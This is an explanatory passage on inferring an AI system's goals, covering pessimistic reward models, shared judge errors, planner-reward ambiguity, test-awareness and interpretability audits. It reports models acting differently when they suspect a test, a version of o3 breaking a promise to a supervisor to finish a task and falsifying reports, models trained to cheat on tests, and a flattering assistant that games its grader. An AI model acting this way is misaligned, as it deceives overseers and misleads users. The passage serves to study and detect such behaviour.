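### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

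Instead of comparing several scorers, designers can train one to give low scores wherever the human comparisons allow it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for the reward model that solves

$$\min_r \max_\pi \left\{ J^{\pi}(r) - J^{\pi_b}(r) + \lambda L(r) \right\},$$

where $\pi_b$ and $L(r)$ are the baseline and the misfit with the human comparisons, as in the derivation of the imitation loss, and $\lambda$ is a weight. There is no KL penalty, and the policy $\pi$ picks the best of $n$ responses according to some reward model.

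In each round of training, the current reward model picks the best of 64 responses to a prompt. A training step then lowers that response's score relative to the score of a baseline response, while the term $L(r)$ keeps the model consistent with people's choices. This removes the advantage of responses that scored well only because no comparison counted against them, while responses that the comparisons support tend to keep their high scores.

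The researchers trained language models with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using either this reward model or an ordinary one. A larger language model judged how often their summaries were better than ones written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
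| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic model did better than with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is unnecessary once the reward model is itself pessimistic. The advantage over ordinary training with a penalty was only 0.6 percentage points on this task. It was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the new method scored 98.3% and the best alternative scored 95.0%.

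The large divergence is relevant when a suspect policy's reference is also flawed. Unlike a KL penalty or a ratio cap, this method let the policy move very far from the reference and still produced decent summaries, because the protection came from the human comparisons. The method's guarantee also depends on those comparisons. If the model can represent the true reward, the result is guaranteed to be close to that of any best-of-$n$ policy that the comparisons cover well. But if the comparisons favour flattery, the term $L(r)$ stops the pessimism from penalising it.

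### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

A scorer can also be pessimistic about unusual responses. Yu and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty when choosing among up to 512 answers. They trained a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The penalty is this network's prediction error, which is larger for unusual responses. Predicting a random network's features instead worked much less well, so the reward model's knowledge of the task helps.

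The small network was trained only on school mathematics problems, then tested on two harder sets. The table gives accuracy when one answer is chosen from 512.

| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

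Ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer worked best on both harder sets. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format. The penalty moved it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

That is a good result when the language model usually behaves well. With the flattering assistant, the same procedure would tend to pick flattery, because the small network learned what is typical from the model's own samples.

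Miao and colleagues measure unfamiliarity against a better baseline for this purpose, the model before reinforcement learning. They penalise each response according to its distance from that model's responses in a compressed representation, which they train to keep only what helps predict human preferences. They show that the penalty is mathematically equivalent to pessimism in that representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were unusually far from the earlier model's responses. If the earlier assistant was mostly honest, a shift to flattery might stand out too, but only if the representation separates flattery from honesty. It might not do so if it was trained on the choices of writers who can't tell praise from a fair assessment.

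### Mistakes that cross company lines

Using scorers from several developers is the obvious way to avoid scorers that share a starting network. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 sentence pairs with the majority view of 100 people on each pair.

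The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones, which gives 2.2 for the nine models. However many similar models Kohli added, the figure could not exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of all pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

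Two other studies also found that judges share errors, but they differ on how much it helps to use judges from different developers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, any number of judges from one family are worth at most 1.9 independent ones, and judges from different families at most 2.9. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed could explain their shared errors. Many of the judges in these studies were general language models, so the exact figures may not hold for dedicated reward models.

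### When agreement counts as evidence

A separate reward model gives independent evidence to the extent that it misjudges different responses than the suspect policy does. Training it on new labels, using another developer's network, and keeping it out of the policy's training all make this more likely. Designers can check whether the mistakes differ by comparing both models' judgements with a set of human judgements they trust.

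Suppose that, of 200 such judgements, the extracted reward gets 60 wrong and the scorer gets 40 wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12, but suppose both are wrong on 35.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the extracted reward that the scorer catches | 48 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| False alarms | 28 of 140 | 5 of 140 |
| Accuracy when the two agree | 90% | 79% |
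| Scorer's accuracy when they disagree | 63% | 83% |

When a separate reward model shares most of its errors with the extracted reward, agreement between them adds little, because the extracted reward was already right 70% of the time by itself. Disagreement is rarer but more informative, so a scorer that closely resembles the suspect policy can still give a credible warning. The absence of a warning is weak evidence that the policy is sound.

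These are averages over many kinds of response, and the mistakes that matter most may be the ones the reward models share. A scorer trained on the writers' choices could catch many other errors in the extracted reward and still miss the flattery every time. A scorer trained on editors' judgements would be more likely to catch it, even if it started from the same network.

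## Evidence from the system's insides and its training history

Labels and reward models can show designers that the assistant flatters people too often, but not why. The assistant might be trying to please the writer, or it might be trying to assess drafts accurately and overrating bad ones by mistake. These faults need different repairs and could lead to different behaviour in other situations. An extracted reward can't distinguish them, because the extraction formula assumes that the policy is good at achieving its goals.

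### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

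Far too many pairs fit. Here are three for an assistant that always flatters:

| Planner | Reward | Resulting description |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Picks the response with the highest reward | 1 for flattery, 0 for the rest | It wants to flatter |
| Picks the response with the lowest reward | −1 for flattery, 0 for the rest | It wants to avoid flattery and always fails |

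A planner that produces the observed policy $\pi$ whatever its reward is compatible with every reward, so behaviour alone can't rule any reward out. Also, if a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ together produce $\pi$, so do their negatives. If $-p$ is the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$.

This is bad news for pessimism. For any policy $q$, the regrets under a reward and its opposite always add up to the same total:

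$$\left[\max_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(R) - J^{q}(R)\right] + \left[J^{q}(R) - \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(R)\right] = \max_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(R) - \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(R).$$

At least one of the two regrets must be at least half of that total. In the running example, the extracted rewards range from −2.30 for vagueness to 0.68 for flattery. Without a KL penalty, a planner that treats both the extracted reward and its opposite as possible cannot get its worst-case regret below 1.49. It could achieve 1.49 by flattering half the time and being vague the other half, and it has no reason to prefer honesty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem with the same bound, half of the worst possible regret.

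Varying the environment doesn't help here, though it can narrow down the goal of an agent known to be optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all of these pairs still fit that behavior.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits also produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing a pair also takes only a few symbols. These claims assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had a very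 short name.

The other half of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair, the one that matches our judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the contrived ones. It has to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, so choosing one sensible pair adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

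Critics object that this shows the sensible pair is complicated but doesn't show that it is more complicated than the behaviour it explains. Human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might use people's real goals and biases. They also argue that the reversal trick would count equally against relying on simplicity in physics, where it is a useful guide. A physicist could alter the laws of nature and the initial conditions so that the changes cancelled out.

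Defenders reply to the point about physics that physicists want to predict events, and all the planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour. The problem arises when someone separates the reward from its planner and optimises it. Defenders also argue that the sensible pair contains a detailed account of which actions are mistakes, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive that account from behaviour alone.

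The first objection leaves the conjecture unproved, but pessimism would have a problem even if the sensible pair were the simplest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability, so a reversed pair that was ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely. That might be enough for a planner that averages over explanations, but one that guards against the worst case would still have to consider the reversed reward, unless someone decided that one in a thousand was too unlikely to matter.

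Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires *normative assumptions* about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's motives. Suppose the assistant's praise for a draft disappears when the designers say that a stranger wrote it. Most of us would conclude that the assistant had been trying to please the writer. But an assistant that wants accuracy and misjudges drafts only when talking to their authors would behave the same way. We dismiss that explanation because it seems contrived, although the behaviour gives us no reason to.

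### When the assumption is slightly wrong

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that small inaccuracies in a standard assumption, such as that the agent is close to optimal, can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. If a researcher gets the discount factor or the transition probabilities wrong by any amount, the researcher cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5.

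For example, suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door A gives a reward of 1. Door B gives a reward of 900, followed one step later by a reward of −1,000. Door B is worth $900 - 900 = 0$ with a discount factor of 0.90 and $900 - 890 = 10$ with a factor of 0.89, so door A is better in the first case and door B in the second. If the agent's factor is 0.89, it chooses B. A researcher who believes the factor is 0.90 must then reject the true reward, because with that reward and a factor of 0.90, the agent should have chosen A.

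Skalse and Abate also prove that almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. For example, an assistant that is honest 50.1% of the time is hard to tell apart from one that is honest 49.9% of the time. If both started from an even split between honesty and flattery, the first slightly prefers honesty and the second slightly prefers flattery. The distance measure ignores the size of a preference, so it counts their rewards as opposites.

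An error in the temperature $\beta$, which sets how randomly the agent acts, is harmless by this measure because it preserves the ranking of policies. It still matters for a lower bound, because doubling the assumed $\beta$ in the extraction formula doubles every difference in reward, so a margin of fixed size has half the effect.

These worst-case results show that an accurate inference isn't guaranteed. They don't show that large errors are typical, and the door example needs huge rewards that nearly cancel. Ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but the researcher would have to be sure of not ruling out the true reward as well. The results about discounting and transitions matter for agents that carry out long tasks, but don't apply to an assistant that gives a single response and stops.

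### Systems that can recognise a test

All this assumes that the researcher sees the system's normal behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that may behave differently during a test, and proves that testing can then identify only a class of systems that look alike under the test. The theorem has three conditions:

- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
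- The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on signs that a test is under way.
- At least two possible systems behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

The proof is that if two systems give every response with the same probability throughout the test, they produce the same distribution of results, so no scoring method can distinguish them. It depends almost entirely on the third condition, which is close to the conclusion itself, so the theorem doesn't show how likely such a pair is in practice. Santos-Grueiro offers an existence proof, a small fine-tuned Llama model that complied when prompts openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when they only implied one.

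A second result in the paper is more useful to designers, because it limits how much a system's behaviour can change. Let $V$ be the largest difference, between testing and real use, in the probability of any kind of action. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations give away. If tests and real use are equally common,

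$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

Suppose a system can guess with at most 55% accuracy whether it is being tested. Then $I$ is about 0.005, and no kind of action can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in real use than in testing. Designers can therefore make tests more informative by making them harder to recognise. But a harmful action that never appears in testing could still occur in up to about 10% of real use, and a realistic test of a high-stakes situation may be difficult to stage.

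### Reading the algorithm

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal but looking inside the agent could. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat it, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may be trying to win money, thinking from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win, thinking from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

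Reading her algorithm would reveal the difference. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if the estimate is below one half. But the reader has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the variables in a neural network have no labels.

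Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate these numbers into text. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation, a list of numbers the model computes while processing text, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train both copies together so that the rebuilt activation is as close as possible to the original.

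When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which makes behavioural tests hard to interpret. The researchers supported the findings with independent methods. This matters because the training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true.

To test whether such tools can uncover a model's goal, researchers give a model a bad goal and ask an auditor to find it. Because they know the goal, they can score the audit. On a benchmark of this kind, AI agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents that couldn't. They could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data, which outside auditors may not have.

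A different approach compares a model's insides before and after fine-tuning, much as the extraction formula compares its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this one neuron at a time in models trained to have hidden behaviours. The changed neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also examined models from which hazardous cybersecurity knowledge had supposedly been removed. Most of the removal methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead, so testing only the models' answers would have been misleading.

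These tools are useful for investigation, but relying on them alone isn't yet justified. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has turned from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. Monitors that translate activations into text already run in production, but the team considers them too unreliable to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

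The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to check.

### Does a network contain a goal to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that internal evidence needs as much interpretation as behaviour. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes, so a pattern that indicates a goal in one may mean nothing in the other. A goal can also depend on things outside the system. An observer may describe a mouse as looking for cheese when it is searching for something yellow and has no representation of cheese. Even a mouse that clearly wants cheese may want this particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

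Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the classifier's limitations might explain the failure.

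The experiment is weak evidence against the tools described above. Sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal, and the classifier had to find a pattern shared by hundreds of separately trained networks. An auditor of one language model can instead study its activations on chosen prompts and compare it with the model it came from.

The conceptual objection is harder to dismiss, but an audit can succeed without answering it. If an auditor reads a model's activations, concludes that the model aims to please writers, and correctly predicts how it will treat a stranger's draft, the interpretation is useful whether or not the goal is an objective property of the network. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. It is also uncertain whether success with planted goals carries over to goals that emerge by accident, which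 may be vaguer or more spread out.

### Changing what a model believes

Designers can also intervene in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models pursue what users and developers want or whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores responses in training. The grader usually rewards what people want, so both goals usually lead to the same behaviour. The researchers separated the two goals by giving models false beliefs.

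They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a feature $f$ of computer code, such as double quotation marks, and users who prefer the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models respond to them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the feature:

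$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - P(f \mid \text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A general liking for double quotation marks raises both probabilities and largely cancels.

The documents had to describe both sides, because in earlier trials they described only one and the models drew conclusions about the other. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style. Stating the preferences in the prompt also works badly, because models may suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 suspected one and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

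To test the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, though less than the original model had. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at establishing whom a single model favours.

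The main experiment compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the gaps in favour of the grader grew on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have grown.

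The researchers then used documents in which the grader and the leadership disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
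|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it saw documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also sided with the grader more than the original models did. The average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

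The experiment controls what the system believes about the people and processes around it, which is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Observers of an unmodified system have to guess those beliefs. The experiment still needs normative assumptions, though only mild ones, because a sufficiently perverse planner could also explain the results. It also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

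Designers could use the method on the flattering assistant. One copy would learn from documents saying that graders reward honest assessments and writers want praise, and the other from documents saying the reverse. If only the second copy flattered people, the assistant probably wanted the grader's approval. If only the first did, it was probably trying to please writers. If both flattered people equally, the result would be ambiguous, because flattery might be a habit that doesn't depend on either belief, or the copies might not have learned what the documents said. Højmark and colleagues found that models rarely recalled the documents in some of their tests.

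### Whether the goal is the right one

If an audit and a belief experiment agree that the assistant seeks the grader's approval, whether it behaves well still depends on the grader. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It would be harder to judge a finding that the assistant aimed to give whatever assessment made people most likely to keep writing. Such an assistant would mix criticism with encouragement, and we couldn't tell from its activations whether people want that from a reviewer.

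The finding also would not make pessimism about the extracted reward safer, because the planner would pursue the system's goal more confidently, as in the coin game.

The finding is more useful for deciding what to ask people. Suppose pleasing the writer and judging the draft accurately call for different responses in 2% of conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six where the goals conflict. Designers who know which two goals to compare can instead choose 300 conversations with that conflict and ask editors to judge them.
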